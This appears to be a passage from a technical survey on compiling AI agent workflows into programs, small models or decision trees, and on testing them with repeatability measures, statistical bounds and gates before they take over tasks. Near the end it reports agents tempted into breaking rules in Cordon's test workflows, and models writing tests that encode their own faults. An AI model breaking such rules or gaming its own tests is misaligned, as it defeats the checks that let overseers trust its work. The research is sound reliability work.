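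Sabouri and colleagues tested the method on 12 request templates from WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, with ten requests per template. One template asks for a line plot if a given measure has changed by more than a given amount since a given date. For each template, a coding agent wrote a program from the template and one successful run. The programs were correct and made the same tool calls in all three repeats of all 120 tasks. The programs read 321 tokens per run. An agent with written instructions based on the same run read 23,138 and was right in all three repeats on 96 percent of tasks. When the researchers combined ten requests into one prompt, the agent's accuracy fell to about 23 percent, while the programs still made no errors.

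Programs written from the run alone worked for the original request but failed on some others from the same template. Programs written from the template alone worked on the unseen requests too. Adding the run to the template mainly reduced model calls, from 1.8 to 1.5 per run, but it also exposed a mistake. The agent in the original run had compared totals when the request called for percentage growth, though both gave the same answer that time. The coding agent noticed this while planning the program and corrected it. The mistake remained in the written instructions, and the agent that followed them scored 67 percent on that template, compared with 87 percent for an agent without instructions.

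Benchmark tasks have templates because somebody designed them that way. In ordinary use, someone has to write the template, or a compiler has to infer it from several traces, as it did for the AppWorld workflows.

Trooskens and colleagues start from a written specification of the inputs, steps and rules instead of from traces. A model writes a function of 20 to 50 lines that fits into existing, tested code for tasks such as database access and retries. In their example, an insurer decides whether to pay for a drug. A model reads the patient's diagnosis and body mass index from a doctor's notes, and code applies the coverage rules. The specification rejects an impossible index of 5, but if the model misread 29 as 31, the value would pass the check and could change the decision.

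The compiler produced correct programs for 384 of 400 tasks that involve choosing a function and filling in its arguments. Tests caught the other 16 programs before use. The compiler wrote a separate program for each task, so this result does not measure how well one program handles many different requests.

Text patterns had failed on invoices, but combining code with model calls matched the model alone on key fields and did better on line items, at 80.4 percent against 74.5. The order of the steps was fixed, but their duration was still unpredictable. The median invoice took 2.7 seconds, while the mean was 10.3 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, one of which lasted three minutes.

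A compiler can also learn from the application itself. In *ActionEngine*, Zhong, Faisal and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore websites in advance and map their pages, the operations available on each page and where those operations lead. For each request, a model uses the map to write a complete program, which then runs without further planning. The system completed 91.2 percent of 655 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark built on simulated websites. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed 82.7 percent with the same underlying model and cost eight times as much per task. Before the system corrected its map using one example of each type of task, its success rate was 73.1 percent.

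Such a map helps with requests that nobody has traced, but a program written for a single request is untested when it first runs. Its search terms must also be set before any results come back, which accounted for about 22 of the remaining failures. A more modest approach keeps the agent directing the work but reduces the number of steps. *Optimizing Agentic Workflows using Meta-tools* (2026) looks for sequences of calls that occur in many different requests and merges each one into a single tool. One such tool finds an employee's identifier and then fetches a document for that employee, without a model call in between.

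### Programs in control from the start

If experts already know the procedure, a developer can write it as a program without first giving the task to an agent. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba in which a program decides what happens next and calls a model only for limited jobs, such as interpreting an error log. A model may help to draft the program. Qiu and colleagues tracked 53 workflows, and more than 90 percent passed their checks within five rounds of discussion between a person and an agent. Some of the rest had contradictory business rules, which their owners had to resolve before anyone could write a program.

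*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a program should control the order of steps, because a model can make a mistake each time it chooses the next one. An agent asked to summarise eight web pages might read one twice and forget another, whereas a loop in a program visits each page once. If every choice has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the chance of 50 correct choices in a row is about 61 percent. This calculation overstates the problem because agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but it explains why long tasks are harder for them.

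Qi and colleagues tested their design on three parts of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. Their program, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 making the judgements, succeeded on 86.8 percent of tasks in at most 15 steps. The same model controlling its own loop had scored 72.1 percent with up to 100 steps, according to the public leaderboard. The step counts may not be comparable, because one step in such a program can include several model calls.

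Qiu and colleagues tested their program on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an itinerary must satisfy many rules. The program produced a fully valid plan for 35.6 percent of 1,000 requests, compared with 18.0 percent for ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents that used the same model. It broke common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, 11 times, compared with 275 for ATLAS. A few lines of code can track which restaurants are already in the plan and exclude them. But the program broke the user's explicit requirements, such as a budget, more often than ATLAS, 336 times compared with 265. Qiu and colleagues say they concentrated on the common-sense rules and that further checks would close the gap.

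Qiu and colleagues tested whether the program had won only because it was given more information about the rules. They added the same rules to the competing agents' prompts and reran 100 of the tasks. The program scored 37.2 and the best agent 24.5. This suggests that enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it in a prompt, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the reported scores do not match the formula given for them. That formula would put the program's score in the main test at about 71.

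Evidence from a wider range of tasks is more mixed. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built systems for 19 tasks and concluded that fixed workflows are generally cheaper and more accurate than agents with the same tools. On questions about financial reports, the workflow scored 75 percent, while the agent scored 32 percent and cost about eight times as much. But on puzzles about dates, the agent scored 93 percent and the workflow 84. On questions about a small table of penguins, a single call to the model without tools scored 93 percent, higher than both the workflow and the agent.

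A program written in advance also can't discover what its author did not plan for. In a simulated science laboratory, both the Alibaba system and an ordinary agent failed at tasks such as working out how plants inherit traits. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better choice to direct exploratory work.

### Small models and decision trees

Even a fixed program may have to call a large model for some steps. Kumar and colleagues try to replace individual calls with code. They collect a call's inputs and outputs from past runs, have a strong model write several candidate functions, and keep the one that reproduces the most outputs. If the function returns no answer, the program falls back to the original model. The danger is that the function returns a wrong answer instead, which doesn't trigger the fallback.

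When code cannot capture the judgement a task needs, a small model may be able to learn it by being trained to reproduce a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* suggests recording an agent's internal model calls, removing personal data, grouping similar calls and training a small model on each group. Its rule of thumb is that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough, far more than the handful of traces used to compile a workflow.

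*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) applies this idea to a home-automation agent already in use. It assigns a model to each place in the code that calls one, so the system needs no extra model to direct requests. But an unusually hard request still goes to the small model if it comes through a place that usually handles easy ones.

A small model can handle a wider range of inputs than fixed code, such as an invoice with a new layout or a request in unfamiliar words. It can also learn a sequence of decisions. *AgentTune* (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on complete runs of an agent with 9 billion. It left the documents that the agent had retrieved out of the training so that the small model would learn to search and combine evidence instead of memorising text. On a benchmark of legal contracts, the small model answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly on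 the first attempt, 4.8 percentage points more than when the documents were included. This accuracy is still far too low for it to take over the task unsupervised.

The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody can read the model to find out what it has learned. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) reports that a tuned model with 8 billion parameters matched much larger models at checking transcripts and cost 46 to 76 percent less. Its output always had the right format. Yet on one question it answered "Pass" in all 53 test cases, which was correct in 48 of them (90.6 percent). The five it got wrong were the cases it should have caught. A reviewer would quickly spot a line of code that always returned "Pass", but finding the same fault in a trained model requires testing enough failing cases and looking at them separately. On another question, adding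 20 synthetic examples of difficult cases to the training data removed every error, so such a fault may be easy to fix once it is found.

Developers can recover some control by narrowing what the model may do. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model that only chooses which of 21 specialised agents should act next. The model learns only from runs whose final plan passed an independent checker. Giving a small model the whole job is riskier. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), replacing the small model that ran an agent with a large one raised the agent's success rate on 40 tasks by 17.5 to 26.7 percentage points, depending on its instructions.

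A decision tree handles a somewhat narrower range of cases than a small model, but people can read its rules. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) builds one gradually from a language model's answers. Each rule pairs a few thresholds with an answer. When the language model's answer contradicts a rule, the tree splits that rule at the first feature on which the old and new cases differ. A rule can be used without the language model only after the model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and cases without a trusted rule go to the model.

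A small decision tree can copy a neural network more closely than a much larger set of trees. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree to imitate a neural network that controls a power grid. The tree had 100 end points and chose the same action as the network in 78.3 percent of situations. A collection of 100 larger trees, with 190,628 nodes in all, agreed with the network only 63.3 percent of the time and was far too big to read. Neither figure shows whether the trees or the network chose the better action when they disagreed.

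Readable rules can also repeat the errors of the model they came from. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes rules and a statistical method arranges them into a tree. The paper warns that the tree inherits the model's biases. A reviewer can at least see a biased rule and remove it.

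## How to tell that a task has become stable

Whatever form a narrow tool takes, it is useful only while the task keeps to the procedure built into it. A developer therefore needs evidence that the task is stable, a word that can mean four different things:

- The same input gives the same output every time.
- Different inputs go through the same sequence of actions.
- New requests are all of kinds that have come up before.
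- The environment, such as the apps and the format of their data, doesn't change.

Any of these can hold while another fails. A weekly job that fetches sales figures, summarises them and emails the summary always follows the same steps, but a model that summarises the same figures twice will usually word the summary differently. An agent may give the same answer to a logic puzzle every time, yet need different steps for the next puzzle. The alarm assistant may work the same way for a year until somebody asks for an alarm that rings only if it is raining. Even if people never ask for anything new, a software update can change how the phone stores the time.

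To build a tool for a task, a developer most needs a settled sequence of actions, because the program will contain that sequence. Repeatable outputs make the tool easier to test, since a test can compare each result with one expected answer. New kinds of request and changes in the environment limit how long the tool will keep working, and past runs give only indirect evidence about both.

### Does a step give the same output twice?

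Jaber and Jaber measured repeatability in what they call a determinism census. They gave an agent each input at least twice and recorded every model call and tool call. They counted a step as deterministic if its output was byte-for-byte identical each time and it never produced an error. Of the 560 recorded steps, 87.1 percent were deterministic.

| Step | Share deterministic |
|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 100% |
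| Extracting fields from text | 100% |
| Routing requests by policy | 100% |
| Inbox: classifying a message | 100% |
| Inbox: calling a tool | 100% |
| Inbox: setting a priority | 92.5% |
| Inbox: summarising a message | 17.5% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of steps. Each row represents 80 recordings, so leaving out the summaries would raise the total to almost 99 percent, while an agent that mostly wrote summaries would score far lower. Jaber and Jaber designed the inputs themselves and chose how often they recurred, instead of taking them from production traffic. They used a single model and 20 to 40 inputs per type of task. They say the experiment that matters is repeating the census on real traffic.

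Two matching outputs for one input are weak evidence that a step is stable on that input. If the step gives its usual answer 90 percent of the time and one particular alternative otherwise, two tries will still match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Matches across a whole row are stronger evidence, because if the step were that unreliable on all 40 inputs, the chance of every pair matching would be below one in a thousand.

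A repeatable step can still be hard to turn into a program. Field extraction was fully deterministic, but Jaber and Jaber's compiler could not reproduce it because the outputs were structured records, which none of its methods could build.

The gap between labels and summaries comes from how models generate text. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same text.

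In practice, a model at temperature zero often doesn't produce the same text each time it gets the same prompt. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change how it carries out the calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how this can change the text. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one comes first. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that kept each result independent of the batch, all 1,000 were identical.

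*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such calculation differences hardly affect tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A ticket about a forgotten password has one obvious label, whereas a summary has many places where two words would do equally well. If each token in a 40-token summary had a 95 percent chance of repeating, the summary would repeat only 13 percent of the time. The census used the model's default temperature, so deliberate randomness in choosing tokens probably added to the variation.

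### Does the agent follow the same procedure?

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the models. On a scale where 1 means every run was identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments scored 0.69. The final messages to the user matched exactly less than 5 percent of the time. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the score for arguments to 0.52.

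Many differences in tool arguments were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. A program can use one of them. Differences in which tools the agent calls are more worrying, because they may mean that the agent hasn't found a settled procedure or that the task doesn't have one.

Yagubyan's models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones vary too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where they could set it. The models tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a task. A developer who switches to a more capable agent may therefore get more varied traces even if the task hasn't changed.

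A procedure can also be stable even when its traces vary. An agent might read the calendar before the alarms one week and after them the next without meaningfully changing the procedure. *ARIA* (2026), a paper on an agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports five checks of a Bluetooth switch. The agent reached the same correct verdict each time, but the number of model calls varied, with a mean of 26.2 and a standard deviation of 5.9. A fair comparison of traces should leave out retries and unneeded calls and ignore the order of independent steps, as El Yadouni and Li's compiler does.

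### Consistent mistakes

An agent that follows the same procedure every time can still be consistently wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each by searching a set of documents. On questions where a model used at most two different sequences of actions, 82 to 87 percent of its runs gave the right answer. When it used four or more, 41 to 65 percent did. Some of this gap exists because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes.

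Consistency is therefore some evidence of correctness, but each model was consistently wrong on 5.5 to 10 percent of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent of the four, and 61 percent of its errors were of this kind. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the automatic marking rejected some correct answers over small differences in wording. As an agent becomes more consistent, repeated runs expose fewer of its remaining mistakes.

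Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistent a task's outcomes are with the score (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail. A developer who chose tasks by this score alone would therefore automate some that the agent always gets wrong. To find a mistake that every run shares, the developer has to compare the results with something else, such as a person's answer or the state of the app afterwards.

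### How many traces are enough?

García-Carrasco and colleagues varied the number of traces they gave their compiler and tried each resulting workflow on ten new cases.

| Task | 1 trace | 3 traces | 5, 10 or all traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Alarms | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Songs | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The single alarm trace contained only one type of alarm and one direction of change, so the compiler made both part of the procedure. It also used the same comparison with the year, such as "before", for every request about songs.

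García-Carrasco and colleagues warn against reading the table as showing that three traces are enough. Each task's requests came from one template, which produced only six or eight different instructions. Three traces revealed what varied in these templates, and further traces mostly added new users and data. If the requests had also varied in some way that the first three traces didn't show, the workflow could have kept failing no matter how many similar traces the compiler received.

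Real requests are likely to vary in more ways than a template. If one request in ten needs an extra step, three randomly chosen traces will all lack it 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and ten will all lack it 35 percent of the time. A developer would need 29 traces for a 95 percent chance of seeing the extra step at least once.

Ten test cases are also too few to establish that a workflow is reliable. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that a perfect score on ten cases is consistent with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. They also drew just one sample of three traces for each task, and a different three might have produced a worse workflow.

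### Microsoft's promotion rules

Malik sets explicit thresholds for how much evidence Microsoft's network-operations system needs. The system has three execution types. In an agent-orchestrated playbook, the agent investigates freely within set limits and uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per run. A hybrid playbook has fixed steps, calls a model only to interpret, classify or summarise, and uses 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A deterministic playbook is ordinary code and uses no tokens.

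A playbook starts as agent-orchestrated and moves towards code as evidence accumulates. Malik gives these default requirements, which an operator can change:

| Requirement | Agent-orchestrated to hybrid | Hybrid to deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | At least 10 | At least 50, as a hybrid |
| Consistency | Same sequence of actions in at least 90% of runs | Model's classifications at least 99% consistent |
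| Tests | Passes tests generated from the traces | Passes the full set of tests without a model |
| Other conditions | No safety violations and no recent human override | Rules cover all input variation seen so far, and a person reviews the code |

A short calculation shows how much the run counts can establish. If a playbook fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

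p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 10 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9 percent, and after 50 it is 5.8 percent. Getting it below 1 percent takes 299 clean runs. The real failure rate may be far lower. But a playbook that fails on one run in ten still has a 35 percent chance of ten clean runs, so an organisation that tries many playbooks will promote some bad ones if it relies on the count alone.

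Requiring 50 successful runs is also weaker than requiring 50 in a row if the system ignores failures in between. One failure in 51 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 5.8 to about 9 percent.

The consistency thresholds have the same weakness in small samples. If nine out of ten runs follow the same sequence of actions, the true rate could be as low as 61 percent. If each hybrid run includes one classification, all 50 classifications in a 50-run sample must match to reach 99 percent consistency, since one mismatch would leave 98 percent. Even if all 50 match, the true rate could still be about 94 percent.

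Fifty clean runs of the hybrid show how well it works, but the new playbook will replace it with a deterministic version that has not yet handled a live incident. Evidence about the new version has to come from the tests and the human review.

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that future requests will resemble past ones. Fifty alerts from one broken switch on one night are closer to one test than to fifty, because a playbook that can handle one of them can probably handle them all. Rerunning a deterministic program on the same input under the same conditions adds no evidence. A developer should therefore count distinct cases, preferably from different days and users.

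Ten runs are better seen as a reason to start a trial than as proof of reliability. They may be enough to start one if somebody is watching and mistakes are minor and easy to reverse. Microsoft's system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month, so its common playbooks could reach 299 runs quickly, but a weekly task would take nearly six years.

Expert review can replace some of those runs. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) set no minimum number of runs for procedures at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend that a new procedure enter shared use only after evaluation, expert review and approval, with a way to undo the change. A scientist who knows the equipment may notice a missing step that hundreds of ordinary runs would not expose. Reviewers still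 need independent evidence. Du and colleagues caution that several agents repeating an interpretation of the same logbook entry do not corroborate one another.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of request

Past requests can also show how likely the next one is to be of a new kind. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of requests so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why it works, take each past request in turn and ask whether it would have been new if it had arrived after all the others. The answer is yes only for a request whose kind appears once, so f₁ / n is the share of past requests that would have been new.

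Suppose a phone assistant has handled 40 requests about alarms. Of these, 24 moved an alarm, nine switched one off and four created one. The other three were one-offs: renaming an alarm, changing its sound and explaining why it had not rung. The estimated chance that the next request will be of a new kind is 3/40, or 7.5 percent.

Software testers use the same idea. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (Imenkamp, Kabierski and colleagues, 2025) uses related estimates to judge whether a stretch of a business event log is long enough to represent the process.

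The estimate depends on what counts as a kind. Imenkamp and colleagues give the example sequence of activities A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E. If each activity is a kind, two of the nine observations (D and E) occur only once, and the estimate is 22 percent. If each pair of neighbouring activities is a kind, six of the eight observations occur only once, and the estimate is 75 percent. For a handback, two requests should count as the same kind only if the same procedure would handle both. Counting every request to move an alarm as one kind may hide a case that needs different code, such as moving an alarm that repeats every weekday.

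Small samples make the estimate unreliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which 15 answers from a language model have six meanings, three of which appear only once. The estimate is 3 out of 15, or 20 percent, but it would have been 13 percent with two such meanings and 27 percent with four.

If a small sample contains no one-offs, the estimate is zero, and Imenkamp and colleagues warn that this can make an incomplete sample look complete. A developer can test for this by fixing the list of kinds and then checking new requests against it. If the next 50 all fit the list, the chance of a new kind is at most 5.8 percent, with 95 percent confidence, according to the formula for clean runs.

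Both methods assume that the mix of requests stays the same. A log from March contains little information about what people will ask for during the December holidays, and neither method can predict a change in the environment.

### Missing failures and rare branches

García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled only from successful traces, and Malik's system extracts its playbooks from successful runs. This is a sensible way to find a working procedure, but it makes a task look more stable than it is. Suppose an agent receives 100 alarm requests and fails on the ten in which two alarms have the same name. The 90 successful traces may all follow the same procedure, and a tool built from them could reproduce every one. Those traces would not show that one request in ten needs a different response, such as a question to the user.

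Failed runs also show what can go wrong, including misleading error messages and actions that only partly take effect. Du and colleagues recommend recording failed and inconclusive attempts along with successful ones. A developer should count all of these attempts when estimating how varied the requests are, even if the compiler learns the procedure only from the successes.

Even a complete log may contain few examples of a rare branch, a path the procedure takes only occasionally. If a branch comes up in 1 percent of requests, there is a 90 percent chance that it won't appear in ten runs and a 61 percent chance that it won't appear in 50. A 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 runs, the same number needed to bring the bound on the failure rate below 1 percent. One example may not be enough to work out how to handle the branch.

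Cleaning up a log can remove its few examples of rare cases. *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021) describes a log of 66 traces that follow six different sequences. A simple method discards the two least frequent sequences and builds a tidy model from the rest. The model fits 60 of the traces but not the six that were discarded. Frequency alone cannot show whether those six were typing errors, which the model is better without, or emergency cases, which contain the steps that matter most.

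Malik's rule that deterministic code must cover all observed input variation has the same limit, because inputs can still vary in ways nobody has observed. Malik acknowledges that the system can promote a playbook too early, after too few examples, and relies on human review and later demotion to catch these cases.

Repeating the task is a slow way to find rare branches. A reviewer can often find them sooner by reading the code and asking what happens if a list is empty, two items share a name or an action succeeds only in part. A developer can then create those cases on purpose. The tool can cover the common branches and leave the rest to the general system, as long as it can recognise a request it wasn't built for.

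## How a tool is tested before it takes over

A gate runs a candidate tool on recorded cases and compares its results with the correct ones. Developers should set the standard the tool must meet before they see any results, because if they already know it got 36 of 40 cases right, they may decide that 90 percent is enough. The gate then accepts the tool, rejects it or returns an inconclusive result. For example, the result is inconclusive if one of the checks never ran, since counting a missing check as a pass would let untested tools through.

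The comparison requires a standard for the right result. The gate can inspect the app afterwards to see whether the task is complete, which tests correctness. Or it can compare the tool's output with the agent's for the same request, which tests only whether the tool matches the agent.

### Running the program again

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites by clicking and typing. When the agent first completes a task, a language model turns the run into a state machine, a set of states joined by actions. One such program adds a contact to a phone. It starts with the contacts app open. Clicking a button leads to a second state, where a blank form is open, typing the first name leads to a third, and so on until the program presses Save. The names and phone number are parameters, so the program can add any contact.

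Before each action, the program checks the screen for the expected elements, such as a text field labelled "First name". If they are there, it acts without calling a model. If not, perhaps because an unexpected dialog has opened, it stops and the full agent takes over from the current screen. On WebArena, replaying a program was 8.5 to 13 times faster than running the agent.

These checks do not show that the task is complete. One version of the contact program went through the steps of filling in the form, pressed Save and reached its final state, but the name was never entered and the phone stored no contact. PreAct therefore tests each new program before keeping it. It resets the device to its original state, runs the program from the beginning and has the benchmark's evaluator inspect the result. It stores the program only if the run reaches the end without an error and the evaluator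 confirms that the task is complete. It requires both because the evaluator can pass a program that did nothing if the app was already in the right state.

Li measured the gate's effect by having the agent attempt each set of tasks twice. The store of programs was empty at the start, so only the second attempt could make much use of it. The table gives the mean number of tasks solved on each attempt. The gain is the change with the gate minus the change without it.

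| Benchmark | Tasks | With the gate | Without the gate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 15 | 9.8, then 11.0 | 11.0, then 9.6 | 2.6 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 6 | 5.0, then 5.2 | 5.2, then 2.8 | 2.6 |
| WebArena (website) | 12 | 6.0, then 2.0 | 5.75, then 0 | 1.75 |

Without the gate, the agent did worse on its second attempt on every platform because it reused faulty programs. It did better with the gate in 13 of 14 paired runs and tied in the other. The exact size of the gain is less certain because the AndroidWorld runs without the gate happened to start 1.2 tasks ahead, which inflates it. Comparing only the second attempts gives differences of 1.4, 2.4 and 2.0 tasks.

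Li takes the similar gains as a sign that the compiler writes faulty programs at about the same rate on every platform. But the benchmarks contain different numbers of tasks, and the gains are 17, 43 and 15 percent of those totals.

With the gate off, Li recorded five programs that carried out every action and still failed. One was the contact program, and another put the wrong formula in a spreadsheet. The formula program failed in all five repetitions of the experiment, but a program for clearing the browser history failed in only two, depending on the state of the browser. PreAct's gate requires only one test run, so it could easily have passed the browser-history program.

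The check before each action made less difference than the gate. In three matched runs on AndroidWorld, programs with the checks solved an average of 0.67 more tasks than programs without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Li suggests that short benchmark tasks contain few surprises for the checks to catch.

The gate's test took a median of 76 seconds on AndroidWorld and 141 seconds on OSWorld, longer than the original runs, which took 47 and 65. Even if replays were instant, it would take two reuses on AndroidWorld and three on OSWorld to save as much time as the test took, so Li's claim that the first reuse makes up for the test can't be true of time.

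On the website tasks, the gate rejected about 83 percent of the programs. The tasks asked for facts such as the best-selling product of a given year, and most of the programs no longer worked when PreAct ran them again. Rejecting them was right, but it left nothing to replay, and PreAct did not call the agent instead. PreAct solved an average of 2 of the 12 tasks on the second attempt. Muscle-Mem, a simpler system that replays recorded actions and calls the agent when they fail, solved an average of 6.25.

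Li then made PreAct call the agent whenever the gate had rejected a task's programs, and PreAct also solved 6.25. This restored the success rate but not the savings, because the second attempt used about 65,000 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for the first.

A program that has passed its tests can still lower an agent's success rate on tasks it wasn't tested on. Li gave the agent programs from six desktop tasks and had it attempt 30 new tasks. The agent chose an unsuitable program for about six of the new tasks and solved 56 percent of the 30, compared with 67 percent in a single run without stored programs.

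### Replaying the record

Jaber and Jaber's gate works from recordings, so it doesn't need an app that it can reset. A developer writes a contract that lists examples, required properties, limits on time and cost, and the share of cases in which the tool must match the agent. The gate runs the tool on every distinct recorded input and by default requires the tool's output to match the agent's byte for byte. The developer can instead set a lower share of exact matches in the contract, or have a language model judge whether differently worded outputs are equivalent.

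The verdict is PASS, FAIL or INCONCLUSIVE, and a tool must get a PASS to be accepted. For example, the verdict is INCONCLUSIVE if the contract calls for a judge and nobody has supplied one. In their experiments, Jaber and Jaber fixed each contract before compiling and never changed a threshold after a verdict.

A tool for sorting support tickets matched the agent on all 40 inputs. The gate rejected a tool for setting message priority because the agent had given conflicting answers on three of the inputs, and a program that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot match both. For extracting fields from text, a model proposed a program that returned the same output for every input. The compiler discarded it after finding an input with a different answer.

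A tool for routing requests matched the agent on 36 of 40 inputs, exactly the 90 percent required to pass. The compiler had used 30 of those inputs to build the tool and held back the other ten. If all four mismatches were among those ten, the tool matched the agent on only six of them. Examples that the compiler has already used mostly test whether the tool can reproduce them, so a gate should report the score on unseen inputs separately.

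Even a high score on unseen inputs would show only that a tool matches the agent it replaces. Jaber and Jaber also ran their system on a stream of 300 support tickets in which new categories appeared over time. The compiled tools answered 253 of them. On inputs that the agent had answered before, the tools matched it 96.9 percent of the time. But 53.8 percent of all the tools' answers differed from the intended labels, because the stream used six labels and the agent had only three. When a ticket needed a label the agent lacked, the agent chose a wrong one and the tools learned to do the same. The tools may also have made some errors of their own, since 125 of their answers were to inputs that the agent had never seen.

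Replaying more recordings would not have revealed the missing labels, so the developer needs some correct answers from another source. In their last validation stage, Trooskens and colleagues compare a program's results with known answers. This caught programs that ran without error but returned wrong values. A few known answers can be enough to expose a common fault. If a person had labelled ten randomly chosen tickets, the tools would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of getting all ten right.

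### Actions that cannot be undone

PreAct can run a program a second time because a benchmark can reset the phone. Li acknowledges that outside a benchmark, rerunning a program that sends an email or makes a payment would repeat the email or payment. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the system cannot restore the earlier state on its own. Its examples include sending an email, posting to a public channel and deleting a file on a server that the system doesn't control.

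Such actions are common among the tools that agents use. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) graded 536 tools on a scale from R0, for tools that only read, to R4, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. Of the 203 tools that do more than read, 115 were in R4. These grades are drafts, and the true share may be higher, because one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and raised 67 while lowering six.

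Testers can rehearse an irreversible action in a copy of the environment, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with AppWorld. Where no copy exists, a model can simulate the outside service. *POLAR* (2026) cites ToolEmu, which simulates tool calls in a sandbox before an agent is deployed. But a rehearsal reveals only the faults that the copy or simulation reproduces. If the real payment service sometimes times out after taking the money and the simulated one never does, the rehearsal will not show whether the tool would pay again.

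Another way is to hold the action back. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes local files in a temporary copy, puts outgoing messages in an outbox, and releases both only after checking the whole task. In 45 workflows designed to tempt an agent into breaking a rule, an unprotected agent broke one every time. Cordon stopped all 45 violations before they took effect, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

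Chen and colleagues designed Cordon to protect live runs, but a gate could also use an outbox to compare the email a tool would send with the one the agent sent in the trace, without sending anything. The rehearsal has to stop, however, at any step that needs a reply. For example, a tool that books a flight and then emails the booking number can't write the email until the airline has taken the booking.

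A system can also let the action happen and then reverse it. According to Waghmare and Sufi, it can restore the earlier state exactly only if it has a complete record of that state and the authority to write it back, and if no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In their experiments with private files, restoring an old copy also erased what somebody else had written since. Merging the two versions preserved the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but someone had to decide how to handle overlapping edits.

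Few systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and even fewer can reverse an effect on the outside world. Some actions can be compensated for instead, such as by refunding a mistaken charge, but the refund may come after the customer has missed a rent payment.

For the remaining actions, a person can approve each of the tool's first real runs, preferably starting with small payments or internal emails. If the traces don't show clearly which irreversible change to make, building no tool is safer. El Yadouni and Li's compiler built none for the Spotify playlist for this reason.

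### Tests written by the tool's author

The model that writes a tool often writes its tests as well. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often such tests detect faults. They used five models to generate programs, kept the faulty ones and had the models write tests for them. A test counted as detecting a fault if the faulty program failed it and a correct program passed. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone.

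*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives a likely reason. A model that sees faulty code may mistake the fault for intended behaviour and write a test that requires it. Konstantinou and colleagues found that having the model reason first or review its own tests did not solve the problem. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its tests, it ended up with almost twice as many as it wrote from the description alone, but they detected fewer faults.

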